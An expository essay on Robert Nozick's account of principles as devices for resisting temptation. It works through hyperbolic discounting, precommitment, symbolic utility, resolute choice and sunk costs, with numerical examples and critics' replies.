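# Robert Nozick on principles as commitment devices in The Nature of Rationality

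## What did Nozick think principles are for?

*The Nature of Rationality* (1993) is a book about rational decision and belief by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Its first chapter, "How to Do Things with Principles", concerns principles of action, which are general rules, such as "never eat snacks between meals", that group many acts and treat them alike. Nozick regarded principles as devices that people use for certain purposes, and he was most interested in how they help people overcome temptation.

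Nozick presented an earlier version of the chapter at Princeton in November 1991, as the first of his two Tanner Lectures, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (Nozick 1991). Most readers knew him for his libertarian political philosophy, but rational choice had been his first subject. In his 1994 review of the book for the London Review of Books, the philosopher Ian Hacking recalled that Nozick had written his 1963 doctorate on individual choice. In 1969 Nozick introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb in which two accepted rules of rational choice lead to opposite choices.

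Nozick begins the lecture by asking why people hold principles. A person could instead act on whim, or work out what serves her best on each occasion and do that. Principles might restrain self-interest or be a way of pursuing it. He lists their functions under four headings: intellectual, interpersonal, personal and intrapersonal (between a person's present and her own future).

### Judgment, trust and identity

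Nozick illustrates the intellectual function of principles with a judge. She could decide each case by choosing whatever result seems best. Under a stricter system, she must first find a principle that fits nearly all the precedents and a range of hypothetical cases, and then apply it to the case before her. If she finds no acceptable principle that yields the result she wanted, she has a reason to reconsider that result. The reason is not conclusive, because she may have failed to think of a suitable principle, and Nozick says there is no mechanical way to tell. If she does find one, the earlier cases support her ruling as four points on a straight line support the prediction of a fifth.

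Only some generalizations support inferences about new cases. If all the coins in someone's pocket are dimes, that is no reason to think that another coin, had it been there, would have been a dime. Scientific laws do support such inferences, and philosophers of science commonly suggest that this is because laws mention no particular objects, places or dates. Nozick noticed that writers on ethics make nearly the same demand of moral principles, which must not name particular persons or nations. He thought this might be a requirement on any generalization that is to support inferences about new cases, not just on moral principles.

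The legal scholar Mark Tushnet had argued that the demand for principle does not constrain judges, because a judge who dislikes where the precedents lead can always find some feature that sets the present case apart. Nozick replied that finding a difference only permits the new ruling. To support it, the judge also needs a plausible principle on which the difference matters, and she may not find one as often as she would like. This seems right, though it makes the constraint a matter of degree. Nozick conceded this, noting that more than one principle may fit any set of past decisions, just as many curves fit any finite set of points.

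The interpersonal function is easiest to see in a contract. One party binds himself to do something later, so the other can take a step that would turn out badly for her if he backed out. He accepts the restriction because he wants her to take that step. Similarly, people who know that someone will keep to his principles even when it is inconvenient can rely on him in their plans, and he benefits from their willingness to do so. A country can also deter certain offences if it is known to retaliate against them on principle, even when retaliation would go against its immediate interests.

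So far this explains why a person would want to *seem* principled. Actually having the principles may be the easiest way to seem to have them, but some people are skilled deceivers. Nozick also says he would not be reassured by a man who sincerely explained that he held a principle because other people need the reassurance. Nozick would wonder how firmly the man held it and what would happen once someone offered the man money to deviate. He would want the man to think the principle *correct*, and to go on thinking so when he meets a counterargument or an inducement. The benefit of being trusted therefore goes to people who have some other reason for holding their principles.

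Nozick inferred from this that belief in correct principles would be useful to the believer even if the idea of a correct principle made no sense, so long as other people could detect the belief and it reliably predicted conduct. Natural selection might then have favoured belief in an objective moral order, whether or not there is one. He offered this as a possibility and cited no evidence for it.

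Someone who needs to be trusted may also have to settle for a cruder principle than the one he thinks best, because other people need to be able to check that he is following it, and the best principle may depend on details of history or motive that they cannot see. Nozick mentions the economist Robert Wilson's argument that auditors keep to fixed procedures that outsiders can verify, even where other procedures would reveal more about a company's finances, because otherwise investors could not tell whether the company had bribed its auditor. However, a principle that is too crude also stops inspiring confidence.

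Nozick is less sure about the personal function. A woman may define herself by her principles ("I am a person with these principles"), and following them for years can give her life more unity. This unity differs from consistency, because an act can be inconsistent with a principle but not with another act, and a person could avoid inconsistency by having no principles. Long-term goals also unify a life, and he asks why people should define themselves by principles when goals might do, but he doesn't settle the question. Later in the lecture he returns to identity when he discusses drawing the line. A person sometimes stops at a clear boundary because she knows that beyond it she would find no special reason to stop at one place rather than the next, and such boundaries define who she is. He accepts the odd implication that a very fortunate person, whose circumstances never carry her far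 in a bad direction, may be less well defined than someone less fortunate.

The intrapersonal function resembles the contract, with one's own later self as the other party. Many projects are worth starting only if one will continue them. A person loses something by breaking a principle that she would not lose by the same act if no principle forbade it, so she is less likely to abandon a project that embodies a principle she will probably still hold. A convinced vegetarian who opens a vegetarian restaurant has this assurance about her own conduct, unlike someone who opens one because vegetables are in fashion. Nozick adds that principles save effort, since a person can ignore options that violate them unless nothing else is good enough.

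### How a preference can reverse

Relying on one's future self goes wrong when temptation arises, and Nozick's account of temptation borrows from the psychologist George Ainslie. It starts from the fact that people discount the future, valuing a reward less the further off it is. Nozick was not convinced that this is rational. It makes sense to allow for the chance that one will die first or that the reward will never come, but one can do that by multiplying the reward's value by its probability. He speculated that evolution gave animals a built-in preference for nearer rewards as a substitute for calculations they could not do. A human being who has this preference and also does the calculation will count the same risk twice.

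Discounting alone does not produce temptation in the sense that matters here, which is a period when someone prefers a smaller, nearer reward to a larger, later one that she prefers both before and afterwards. For that, the shape of the discounting has to be right. Psychologists often use a hyperbolic curve:

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is the present value of a reward, A is its size, D is its delay, and k measures the person's impatience. A person with k = 1 per day might choose between 50 units on day 10 and 100 units on day 13.

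| Day of valuation | Value of 50 units on day 10 | Value of 100 units on day 13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 9 | 25 | 20 |
| 10 | 50 | 25 |

On day 0 she prefers the larger reward by a wide margin. On day 8 she values the two equally, and by day 9 she prefers the smaller one. Her preference changed only because time passed, since she learned nothing new and neither reward changed.

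This cannot happen under exponential discounting, where a reward loses the same proportion of its value for every day of delay. The larger reward always comes three days after the smaller one, so the ratio between their values stays constant. If each day of delay takes off 10%, the smaller reward is worth about 69% of the larger on both day 0 and day 9. If each day takes off 30%, the smaller reward is worth more throughout, and the person is impatient but not in conflict with herself. On the hyperbolic curve with k = 1, however, lengthening a delay from one day to two cuts the value by a third, while lengthening it from thirteen days to fourteen cuts it by only about 7%. The three-day gap therefore matters much more when the rewards are near.

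The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of someone who wants to save for retirement. She intends to save every month, but each time she has the money, she prefers one more small indulgence before she starts. The entry also cites experiments suggesting that humans and other animals discount future rewards in a way that often makes their preferences reverse over time.

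It is less clear how much ordinary temptation comes from discounting. *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?* (2021), a commentary on Ainslie's work, argues that he gives discounting too much weight as the problem willpower has to solve, partly because animals in nature rarely face choices that differ only in when they get to consume something. The economist Thomas Schelling had made a related point in *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), joking that a man furiously scratching his hives would need a discount rate of 100% per hour or per minute, which compounds to an annual rate too large for a calculator. The cause may not matter much for Nozick's purposes at this stage, because his problem arises whenever a preference temporarily reverses, and hyperbolic discounting is one explanation of why it would.

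### Which preference should count?

The economist Amartya Sen asked Nozick why the person should resist the smaller reward. On day 9 she really does prefer it, and to call this preference a temptation is already to favor her day 0 preference over it.

Nozick answered by dividing the time into three intervals. She prefers the larger reward during A, the smaller one during B, and the larger one again during C, after the smaller reward has passed. In the example, A runs from day 0 to day 8, B from day 8 to day 10, and C from day 10 to day 13, so she prefers the larger reward for eleven of the thirteen days. Her later attitudes also favor the larger reward, since she soon regrets taking the smaller one but stays glad of taking the larger one. He concluded that B is an unrepresentative sample of her own view, and that resisting is right because she prefers the larger reward most of the time. He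 liked this test better than an appeal to her interests, or to the greatest total utility over a lifetime, because it stays close to what she actually wants.

Nozick called the test "defeasible, not conclusive", and asked whether it would still be clear that she should resist if B lasted longer than A and C together and we ignored her feelings afterwards. Another reason for caution is that the result depends on when we start counting. If she first hears of the two rewards on day 8, the margin shrinks to three days against two, even though the rewards have not changed.

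Comparing how long each preference lasts also ignores who suffers from the decision. Schelling recalls that as a boy he admired the polar explorer Admiral Byrd and resolved to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He made the decision at bedtime, when he was warm, woke up cold in the night and cursed it, and then made it again at the next bedtime. The warm boy's preference probably lasted more hours, but he was inflicting a discomfort that he did not feel, and Schelling still did not know whose side to take. He was just as unsure about people who lapse by giving their overcoat to a shivering stranger and regret it later. The majority test would call the generosity a temptation if the regret lasted long enough. These cases do not refute the test for snacks and cigarettes, but they suggest that it works best where hardly anyone doubted the answer.

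### Devices for getting past temptation

If she ought to hold out for the larger reward, she needs a way to resist the smaller one during interval B. Nozick takes four methods from Ainslie: making the smaller reward impossible to get, attaching a penalty to it, keeping one's attention off its attractions, or adopting a general principle against taking it.

Odysseus is the standard example of the first. In Homer's poem, the Sirens' singing lures sailors to their deaths, and Odysseus wants to hear it and survive. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to add more rope if he begs to be let go. When the song begins, he does want to go, but the ropes hold him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, he takes away his later self's power to interfere rather than trying to persuade that self to cooperate.

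This is precommitment, an act done in advance that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. Schelling collected everyday examples. A company dining room took lunch orders by telephone at 9:30, when people had just had breakfast and their resolve was high, and served only what they had ordered then. This removed the option of choosing something else at lunchtime. An alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom leaves the option of going back to sleep but makes it less attractive.

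A bet with another person also works by reducing the gain from taking the smaller reward. Suppose that on day 0 the person in the example bets 30 units that she will not take the smaller reward, with the loser paying immediately. Taking the 50 units on day 10 would then leave her with 20, less than the larger reward's present value of 25. The larger reward is also worth more to her on every earlier day, so interval B disappears. A bet of 10 units would be too small, because she would still have 40 units left after taking the smaller reward on day 10 and paying the bet.

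Steering one's attention away is easier and needs no one else's help, but it leaves the smaller reward as easy to take as before, so it works only while one keeps one's attention off that reward. Nozick suggests a related technique of his own: asking what one would advise a child or a friend to do in the same situation, and then following that advice.

For Nozick, justifying a principle means showing that it performs its function better than all of these alternatives would, given the drawbacks of each. A principle has the advantage of requiring no rope, crew or betting partner. But it is hard to see how it can do anything, since someone who has adopted a principle against snacking can still reach the snack, and nobody will fine her for eating it. Nozick answers that the principle makes this one snack stand for all the others, so she no longer weighs it alone.

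## How does adopting a principle help someone resist temptation?

Nozick first considers whether grouping acts under a principle could help just by making a person's attitudes toward them more alike. For example, someone who groups snacks under one principle would rank them all higher or lower together when comparing them with other things she might do. She need not value them all equally, because each snack also belongs to other classes (eating a slice of birthday cake is also a courtesy to the host). Nozick concludes that this effect alone would not enable anyone to resist temptation, because a person could value snacks less in general and still want this one more than any alternative.

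A principle against snacking helps someone resist a biscuit because it makes that one snack stand for all the others. Nozick says it is as if she had made it true that if she eats this one, she will eat them all. The pleasure of the later snacks and the poor health they would cause are both far off, and at that distance she cares far more about her health. She now counts the harm of all that snacking as a reason not to eat the biscuit in front of her.

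Nozick acknowledges that eating one snack does not force someone to eat the rest. But he thinks that adopting the principle creates a tie between these acts, so that the penalty for breaking it once becomes the disutility of breaking it always. He leaves it to others to find out how people do this, and he thinks the effect won't last if they do it too often.

### Adding up the rewards

Nozick gives no figures, but the earlier example can illustrate the idea. Suppose that every ten days the person chooses between 50 units and 100 units three days later. She has k = 1 per day, as before, and decides one day before the first smaller reward. She links several of these choices, which is known as bundling, so that she must take either the smaller reward every time or the larger one every time. She then adds up the discounted values of each series.

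| Number of linked pairs | Smaller reward every time | Larger reward every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 29.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 31.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 33.0 | 33.5 |
| 5 | 34.2 | 35.7 |

When four or more pairs are linked, she values the larger rewards more in total, because she is still far enough from the later pairs to prefer the larger reward in each. In the second pair, for instance, she values the smaller reward at 4.2 and the larger at 6.7. Linking would not change the preference of someone who discounted exponentially, because the ratio between her two totals would be the same as in a single pair.

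Bundling can help someone resist a temptation the day before it arrives but fail once the reward is immediately available. If she does the same sum when she can have the first 50 units at once, the smaller rewards in five linked pairs total 59.8 and the larger ones only 41.5. She would have to link about 200 pairs, more than five years of choices, before the larger rewards were worth more. That number depends heavily on how impatient she is. With k = 0.5, four pairs would be enough, even with the first reward immediately available.

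She could also take the first smaller reward and then hold out for the larger one every time, which she likes better than either series. On the day before, with five pairs, this option is worth 40.7 to her, compared with 34.2 for always giving in and 35.7 for never giving in. The principle can therefore help her only if she doesn't believe she will give in just this once.

### Why "just this once" is hard to believe

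Nozick would ask someone tempted to break her principle what is special about this occasion. If it is like all the others, whatever leads her to give in now will presumably do so next time. She may find some difference (it is Friday, or she is on holiday), but that helps only if she has reason to think that the difference will matter to her later and that she will not then find another one. Making an exception amounts to adopting a new principle, and she needs more reason to expect to keep the new one than she had to expect to keep the old one.

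A lapse is therefore evidence about her future conduct, and it may also change that conduct. If she has adopted no principle, Nozick expects the lapse to make her only slightly more likely to snack again, because people tend to repeat what they enjoyed. Breaking a principle does more damage, because it removes a barrier to snacking, and noticing this may discourage her. She may take the lapse as a sign that she will fail again, try less hard, and fail as a result. She may even doubt that she can keep any other principle against a temptation this strong.

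These links would have to be strong. In the example with five pairs, holding out loses her 5 units of present value on the first pair and gains her about 6.6 on the other four. She gets the full gain only if a lapse now makes all the later lapses certain and holding out now prevents them. If a lapse only makes the later ones more likely, it has to raise the probability of each by about 76 percentage points for holding out to be worthwhile. With ten pairs the figure falls to about 51. Eating one biscuit probably doesn't often have so large an effect on her later choices, or give her such strong evidence about them. Either she must think of a much longer series, or something else must add to the weight of this one act.

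### Symbolic utility

Nozick thought a principle helps someone resist temptation because an act can symbolize other acts, and this symbolism matters to the person apart from what the act causes or is evidence of.

Nozick models symbolic utility on Freud's account of neurotic behavior. A man washes his hands over and over because washing stands for getting rid of guilt. Nozick points out that the symbolism explains this only if the man also wants to be free of guilt and credits the washing with the value he places on that. The utility is ordinary, but its connection to the act is new. Decision theory already credits an act with the value of what it causes, and Nozick would also credit it with the value of what it stands for.

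One sign that an act has symbolic utility is that people keep doing it despite strong evidence that it does not have the effect they claim for it. Nozick suggests that some antidrug measures survive because they symbolize reducing drug use. He thinks such attachments can be dangerous, and mentions people who died in duels to maintain their honor, but he does not want to get rid of symbolic meanings altogether. A romantic gesture, for example, is no worse for being symbolic. An act can also symbolize things other than further acts of the same type, such as being a certain sort of person. Refusing a snack might symbolize being someone in control of her life.

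In *Rationality, Evolution, and Symbolic Utility*, a doctoral thesis on Nozick's book, Barron (2001) uses this last possibility to separate the symbolic link from the evidential one, a distinction he thinks Nozick left blurred. Someone moved by the evidence keeps the principle to avoid the later lapses that a breach would predict, while someone moved by the symbolism keeps it because she does not want to be the sort of person who breaks it, whatever happens later. The distinction is clear, but it changes the account somewhat, because the weight on the present snack no longer comes from the other snacks.

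Nozick argues that symbolic utility, unlike expected value, need not be proportional to probability. A one-tenth chance of reaching a goal need not have a tenth of the goal's symbolic utility, because taking that chance may not symbolize the goal at all. Certainty can also have a meaning of its own, so that going from 90% to 100% matters more to people than going from 80% to 90%. He compares this to inflation, where a rise from 9% to 10% causes more concern than a rise from 16% to 17% because double digits, a threshold that depends on our counting in base ten, symbolize inflation that is out of control.

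### Does it need a separate term?

Nozick gave symbolic utility its own term beside causal and evidential expected utility. A decision theorist might instead include symbolic meanings in the description of the outcomes, so that one outcome of refusing the snack would be "healthier, and proud of having refused", and then calculate expected utility as usual. Nozick resisted this partly because of the trouble with probabilities and partly because people may want to give symbolic meanings more weight in some kinds of choice than in others. Barron quotes a further argument from the book. The utility of an act can depend on a person's reasons for doing it. Adding that utility to the consequences gives her a new reason for the act, which may change its utility again, and so on without end.

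Barron sets out the objections that the philosopher David Christensen (1995) raised in his critical study of *The Nature of Rationality*. Christensen points out that utilities other than symbolic ones also vary with context. What counts as brave or rude depends on what else a person could have done, and someone who goes to a concert only to be seen there may enjoy the music less, for reasons that need not be symbolic. On probabilities, he argues that if defending the Alamo has the same symbolic value whether the defenders win or lose, one can include that value in both outcomes.

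Barron replies that this concedes most of Nozick's point, because a value that is the same in every outcome does not depend on their probabilities. But the algebra favors Christensen. If p is the probability of each outcome, u its ordinary utility and s a symbolic utility that all the outcomes share, then

Σ p(u + s) = Σ pu + s

since the probabilities sum to 1. The total is the same whether s goes inside the outcomes or stands outside them, so a case like the Alamo cannot show that the theory needs a separate term. Cases in which the odds themselves change what the act means are harder for him. A theorist could still count "saved him for certain" and "saved him by a lucky gamble" as different outcomes, but the more finely she divides outcomes in this way, the fewer choices the expected-value formula rules out.

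Barron thinks the strongest objection is that many decision theorists use utilities only to summarize what a person chooses. For them, there is no further fact about how much of her preference was symbolic, and they could measure it only by asking how much of some other good she would give up for the symbolic act.

Cooper (2008), Barron's thesis supervisor, gives the fullest defense in *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility*. He draws on the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who showed in 1926 how to work out a person's beliefs and desires from her choices among bets. The method requires some propositions that she does not care about in themselves, which Ramsey called ethically neutral. If she would be pleased to see a coin land heads even with no money on it, her bets on the coin will misrepresent her beliefs. Ramsey therefore had to recognize non-neutral propositions as well, and Cooper argues that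 symbolic utility resembles these closely enough to belong to the framework from which expected utility is constructed. On his view, expected utility is an approximation that is good enough when nothing symbolic is at stake.

Nozick says that we should measure utilities only in situations where the acts have no relevant symbolic or evidential connections, which supports giving symbolic utility its own term. However, this argument shows more clearly that we must keep symbolic attachments out of the measurement than that we must give them a separate term afterwards. A theorist could measure ordinary utilities in such situations and then include the symbolic ones in the outcomes, as Christensen proposed.

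For temptation, a more pressing doubt is whether people can create symbolic links when they need them. Barron reports that the philosopher Paul Moser asked what psychological mechanism would produce such links, and whether people could create them between any two things. Moser also suggested a simpler explanation for why a smoker holds out: he wants not to want cigarettes. Barron finds this plausible for smoking, but not for acts like attending a funeral, and he doubts that people can come to believe in a principle just by deciding to. If they could, people struggling with addictions would have discovered the method long ago. This seems to me the weakest part of the account, since evidence and discouragement may be too weak to make one snack count as all of them, and nobody has explained how to supply the rest.

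### Why "all", and why not "always give in"?

Nozick argues that a person in the middle of a temptation would not adopt the opposite principle, of always taking the nearer reward, because temptations are spread out over time. At any moment she is close to one of them and far from most of the others, and she does not want to give in to the distant ones. In the example, on the day before the first smaller reward, she prefers the smaller reward in that pair and the larger one in every other pair.

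Nozick goes further and says that the desire always to give in never becomes the stronger one. Going by the figures, this seems not quite right, because when the first 50 units are available immediately, she prefers giving in all five times to holding out all five times. But she would still rather give in now and hold out later, which is worth 66.5 to her at that moment, so she has no reason to commit herself to giving in every time. Nozick adds that if there were a period when the desire always to give in was stronger, she would soon overturn any principle she had adopted during it.

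The same reasoning explains why principles cover all cases of a kind rather than most of them. If a person's principle is to skip most desserts, she can always count tonight's as an exception, so eating it doesn't break the principle or stand for eating dessert on other nights. Yet skipping most desserts may be all that her health requires. Nozick observes that people get around this problem by applying "all" to groups of cases instead of single ones. A person can resolve to skip dessert on most evenings *every week*, and then each week stands for all the weeks. A teacher who wants to give few A grades can grade every class on a curve.

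Nozick counts the universal form of principles as evidence for his account, since a device that works by making one case stand for all cases would have to refer to all of them. He also mentions a rival explanation, that principles may simply state reasons, and reasons may apply universally unless something defeats them. He asks why reasons should take that form when "for the most part" would fit the same percentage of cases, which is a fair question but doesn't rule out the rival explanation.

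### Choosing a principle and drawing the line

The principle that would do a person the most good if she kept it may not be the best one to adopt, because she may break it. Nozick says she should consider how likely she is to break it and how much harm that would do. Suppose a strict diet does her 100 units of good if she keeps it, a milder one does 60, and breaking either does 40 units of harm. If she has a 50% chance of keeping the strict diet and a 90% chance of keeping the milder one, the strict diet has an expected value of 30 and the milder one 50. Trying the strict diet first and keeping the milder one in reserve is also risky, because after failing at the first she may no longer believe that she will keep the second.

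The principle should also be specific enough that she can tell when she has broken it. "No biscuits before dinner" works better than "eat sensibly," which would let her decide later that a third biscuit is sensible.

The consequences of breaking a principle help deter a person from doing so, but Nozick warns against maximizing them by adopting a further principle never to break any principle. Every breach would then stand for the collapse of all her principles. This might make breaches rarer, but even the slightest one would have much greater consequences. For example, a person who broke a principle by eating one biscuit would have reason to doubt that she could keep her promises.

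She also cannot escape this disutility by reasoning, after one snack, that the damage is already done. If the first snack carries the disutility of all snacks, so does the next one. She could drop the principle, but then she would face the outcome she adopted it to avoid.

Drawing a line, which Nozick connects with identity, also protects a person from her own later reasoning, even when nothing tempts her. An official who has accepted coffee from a contractor may see no particular reason to refuse lunch, and then no particular reason to refuse theater tickets, even if she is neither greedy nor impatient. She does better to stop much earlier, at a line that stands out, such as accepting no gifts at all, even though a cup of coffee does no harm.

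An official who limits the value of gifts she will accept needs a line that stands out, because she must be able to recognize it again later. Nozick connects this with Schelling's work on coordination, in which two people who cannot communicate try to choose the same thing by looking for an option both will see as special. The official has a similar problem with her own later self. A limit of twenty dollars might be reasonable, but when someone offers her a gift worth twenty-two, she may not see why twenty was the right place to stop.

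## Is it rational to keep the principle, and does the method work?

If eating one biscuit doesn't force a person to eat the rest, a clear-headed woman who has sworn off snacks could eat this one and return to her principle tomorrow. The philosopher Michael Bratman raised an objection of this kind against Ainslie, who thinks people resist temptation by treating each choice as a sign of how they will choose later. Eating the biscuit may be a sign that she will eat more, but that doesn't mean it will cause her to. If her later choices don't depend on this one, refusing the biscuit only spares her discouraging news about herself.

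In a thought experiment by Ainslie and the psychologist John Monterosso, an angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that he will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever he does now. He then has no reason to refuse the cigarette in front of him. If the angel says instead that he will never smoke again after today, he still has no reason to refuse, because one more cigarette does little harm. Ainslie concludes that refusing makes sense only while the future is in doubt, and that the present choice matters as a precedent. But a critic can reply that the smoker's character may already have settled whether he will keep smoking, even though he doesn't know which it will be. He can then reason that smoking now is better in either case. The same reasoning supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Nozick would not have found it decisive, because he gave some weight to what an act is evidence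 of as well as to what it causes.

Nozick answers "just this once" by saying that nothing distinguishes this occasion from the next. This answer works when someone will have the same reason to lapse every day. It also works when a lapse does real damage. Relapse researchers have reported that drinkers, dieters and smokers suddenly become less confident that they can resist after they first give in, which they call the abstinence violation effect. Drinkers seem to crave alcohol when they believe they have had some, whether or not the drink contained any.

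The answer is much weaker against someone with a good record. Suppose she has refused forty snacks in a row and regards all the occasions as alike. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate her chance of lapsing next time, adds one to the number of past lapses and divides by the number of occasions plus two. If she refuses the forty-first snack, the estimate is 1/43, or about 2%. If she eats it, the estimate is 2/43, or about 5%. In the earlier example with five pairs of rewards, holding out required a shift of about 76 percentage points. Even for someone with no record, the estimate would be one third if she refused the first snack and two thirds if she ate it. These figures leave out discouragement, but they show that the likeness of the occasions also counts against Nozick, because it makes forty refusals better evidence of what she will do next than one lapse.

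### Keeping a plan because one made it

The philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier argued that a rational person can carry out a plan because she adopted it, even when she now prefers to do something else. On this view, known as resolute choice, she needs no penalty and no change in the utility of the act, so perhaps the biscuit does not have to stand for anything.

Johanna Thoma examines their arguments in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), using the example of someone who likes to watch television on her coffee break. She wants to watch one episode and then work. After one episode she will prefer to watch another, and after the second she will wish she had stopped at one. If she foresees this and expects to act on whatever she prefers at the time, she can choose only between no episodes and two. She prefers none to two, so she has a dull break.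 If she were resolute, she would watch one episode and stop, which she prefers at every moment to watching none.

McClennen defends resolution on the grounds that it leaves the woman on her coffee break better off at every moment than the dull break would, so her earlier and later selves both gain by cooperating. Gauthier started from David Hume's example of two farmers who would each gain by helping the other harvest. One farmer's field ripens first, and once his harvest is in, he gains nothing by returning the favor. His neighbor foresees this and doesn't help him, so each harvests alone. They could do better if the first farmer could sincerely promise to help. Gauthier thought he could, provided that he regards a promise as a reason to act whenever keeping it leaves him better off than if he had never made it. The woman's resolution passes the same test, because even after the first episode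 she prefers stopping there to having watched nothing.

Thoma replies that the farmers want the same things throughout, whereas temptation changes what a person wants. After the first episode, the woman likes the plan of watching two best, so resisting is not the best strategy by her present preferences. Gauthier later pointed out that she still prefers to resist at tomorrow's coffee break, much as Nozick observed that a person is close to only one temptation at a time. But she would prefer a strategy of resisting every day except today. Only a commitment to treating similar cases alike would rule that out, and Thoma argues that a person can pursue her ends efficiently without such a commitment. The "just this once" objection therefore applies to resolute choice as well.

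Thoma also doubts that earlier and later selves can cooperate. If they are like separate people, the later self never agreed to anything. She is like a farmer who comes back from a break to find that his neighbor has harvested the rest of his field, hoping for a favor in return. If they are one person, that person has changed her mind. She doesn't have to carry out her old plan, just as a farmer doesn't have to help a neighbor who no longer wants help.

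Thoma thinks the main question is whether the temporary preference reflects the person's deeper desires. If the woman wants to finish her work all along and only loses sight of this, stopping after one episode is rational simply because it gets her what she wants. Thoma sees a use for resolution mainly where a person's deeper desires would support either ranking. Sticking to one ranking then lets her avoid the dull break, which is worse than one episode on both rankings.

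Sometimes the momentary preference is the better guide. In an example Thoma takes from the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, a woman makes a well-informed resolution to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labor. The example seems to count against Nozick's majority test, under which her request could be a temptation because labor is short and she may have held to her resolution for months.

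On Bratman's own account, it can be rational to keep a rule even if one lapse would not lead to others. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, imagines someone who enjoys wine with dinner but wants to work afterwards, and so has a rule of drinking only one glass. Midway through dinner, she values a second glass more highly than keeping to the rule, just this once. Bratman argues that her rule has a better claim to represent where she stands because, unlike the passing preference, it organizes her thought and action over time. He also thinks that plans are useful only if people don't readily abandon them, which creates a presumption in their favor. But a clear present preference normally overrides that presumption, and he says that ignoring it for the sake of a plan would normally be "policy worship". This case is different because she knows she would regret the second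 glass and would be glad to have refused it.

In a footnote, Nozick asks whether anticipated regret would weigh enough with a tempted person to change her choice. Bratman can reply that he is explaining what it is rational for her to do, which may differ from what she will do. His explanation suits the wine example well, because a second glass spoils that evening's work and gives her something definite to regret. But one cigarette does a smoker hardly any harm. If he regrets it, presumably he sees it as one of many or cares about having broken his rule. The first reason depends again on the link between one act and the rest, and the second assumes that the rule already matters to him.

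### Is it irrational to care about wasted effort?

Someone who has kept a principle for months may also keep it because she does not want to waste the effort. Economists would call that effort a sunk cost and tell her to ignore it, since nothing she does now can recover it. Nozick thought this might be the right rule for making money but not for decisions in general. People think their promises to others, and the projects they have spent years on, matter for more than what they will bring in the future. He also thought honoring sunk costs could help a person resist temptation.

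Nozick gives the example of someone who wants to see many plays this year but knows that she will often prefer to stay home when the evening comes. She buys the tickets early, although she could get them at the door. On a rainy evening, she goes because she doesn't want to waste the money. If honoring sunk costs is irrational, she is using one irrational tendency to control another. Nozick says that people offered a pill that would stop them from honoring sunk costs might be unwise to take it. Whether they should would depend on how often the tendency helps them, how often it hurts them, and how much is at stake each time.

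Nozick thinks loyalty to a tested principle also relies on the tendency to honor sunk costs. A woman might tell herself that if she can't stick to this principle after so much effort, she has little hope of sticking to another. He argues that she can expect to keep the old principle more reliably than a new one only because she is known to care about what she has invested in it, so someone who never honors sunk costs could not make the same prediction.

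That seems too strong. Nozick says that a person who finds it rewarding to keep a principle becomes more likely to keep it again. She may also have learned when temptation tends to arise and what helps her resist it. *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* distinguishes caring about the past for its own sake from treating it only as evidence about the future, as when several failed diets suggest that the next one will fail. Someone indifferent to wasted effort could still use her record as evidence. Caring about the effort is therefore only one of the things that could make her more loyal to the principle.

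In a 1996 criticism of Nozick's argument, David Ramsay Steele imagined a person who refuses a free ticket and insists on paying for it. If paying is what gets her to the theater, Nozick seems to have given her a reason to pay, which looks absurd. Whether it is absurd depends on the ticket's price, how much she values going, and how much paying raises her chance of going. Suppose she values an evening at the theater at 40 units when she thinks about it calmly, and the ticket costs 15. Paying is then worthwhile if it makes her more than 37.5 percentage points likelier to go. Probably few people need that much help. Nozick's theatergoer pays less for the help because she would have to buy a ticket at the door anyway if she went, so buying early costs her extra only on the nights she stays at home.

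The philosopher Susan Hurley made Steele's case harder by asking Nozick whether a person can expect to honor a cost if her only reason for incurring it was to make herself honor it later. Someone who buys a ticket early wants the seat, but someone who turns down a free ticket and pays for one knows that her money bought only pressure on herself. On a wet evening, she may not feel that staying home wastes anything.

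Thomas Kelly offers a different defense in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). He argues that a person can reasonably care whether past efforts were in vain, and says that someone who acts to keep them from being in vain "redeems" them. The efforts may be other people's, such as sacrifices others made for a project she finishes. On this view she is not making a mistake about costs, because her goal is partly about the past. This would justify honoring some sunk costs even when there is no temptation to overcome.

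It is less clear that a wish to make past effort worthwhile would keep anyone to a principle. Gilbert Harman, a discussant of Nozick's lectures, noticed that people often adopt new goals so that their past efforts will turn out to have been useful, as Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) reports. A dieter could likewise decide that the purpose of a month without dessert was to earn a week of it.

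### Theater tickets in Ohio

Nozick knew of an experiment that Arkes and Blumer (1985) reported in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*. They studied the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets for the Ohio University Theater. After each person asked for a ticket, the seller charged a randomly assigned price of $15 (the normal price), $13 or $8, and explained any discount as a promotion. The researchers left out six people who had bought tickets as couples and counted how many tickets each of the other 54 used.

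| Price paid | Buyers | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

Buyers who had paid full price used more tickets than either of the other groups in the first half of the season, which covered about six months. The groups did not differ significantly in the second half. Discounts had been assigned at random, so Arkes and Blumer concluded that people went more often because they had paid more.

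The evidence is fairly thin. The first-half differences were significant on one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction, but would have narrowly missed the usual threshold on two-tailed tests. Also, if people go to the theater to avoid wasting money, those who paid $8 should have gone less often than those who paid $13, but the two groups used almost the same number of tickets. Perhaps a discount of any size made the plays seem less worth seeing.

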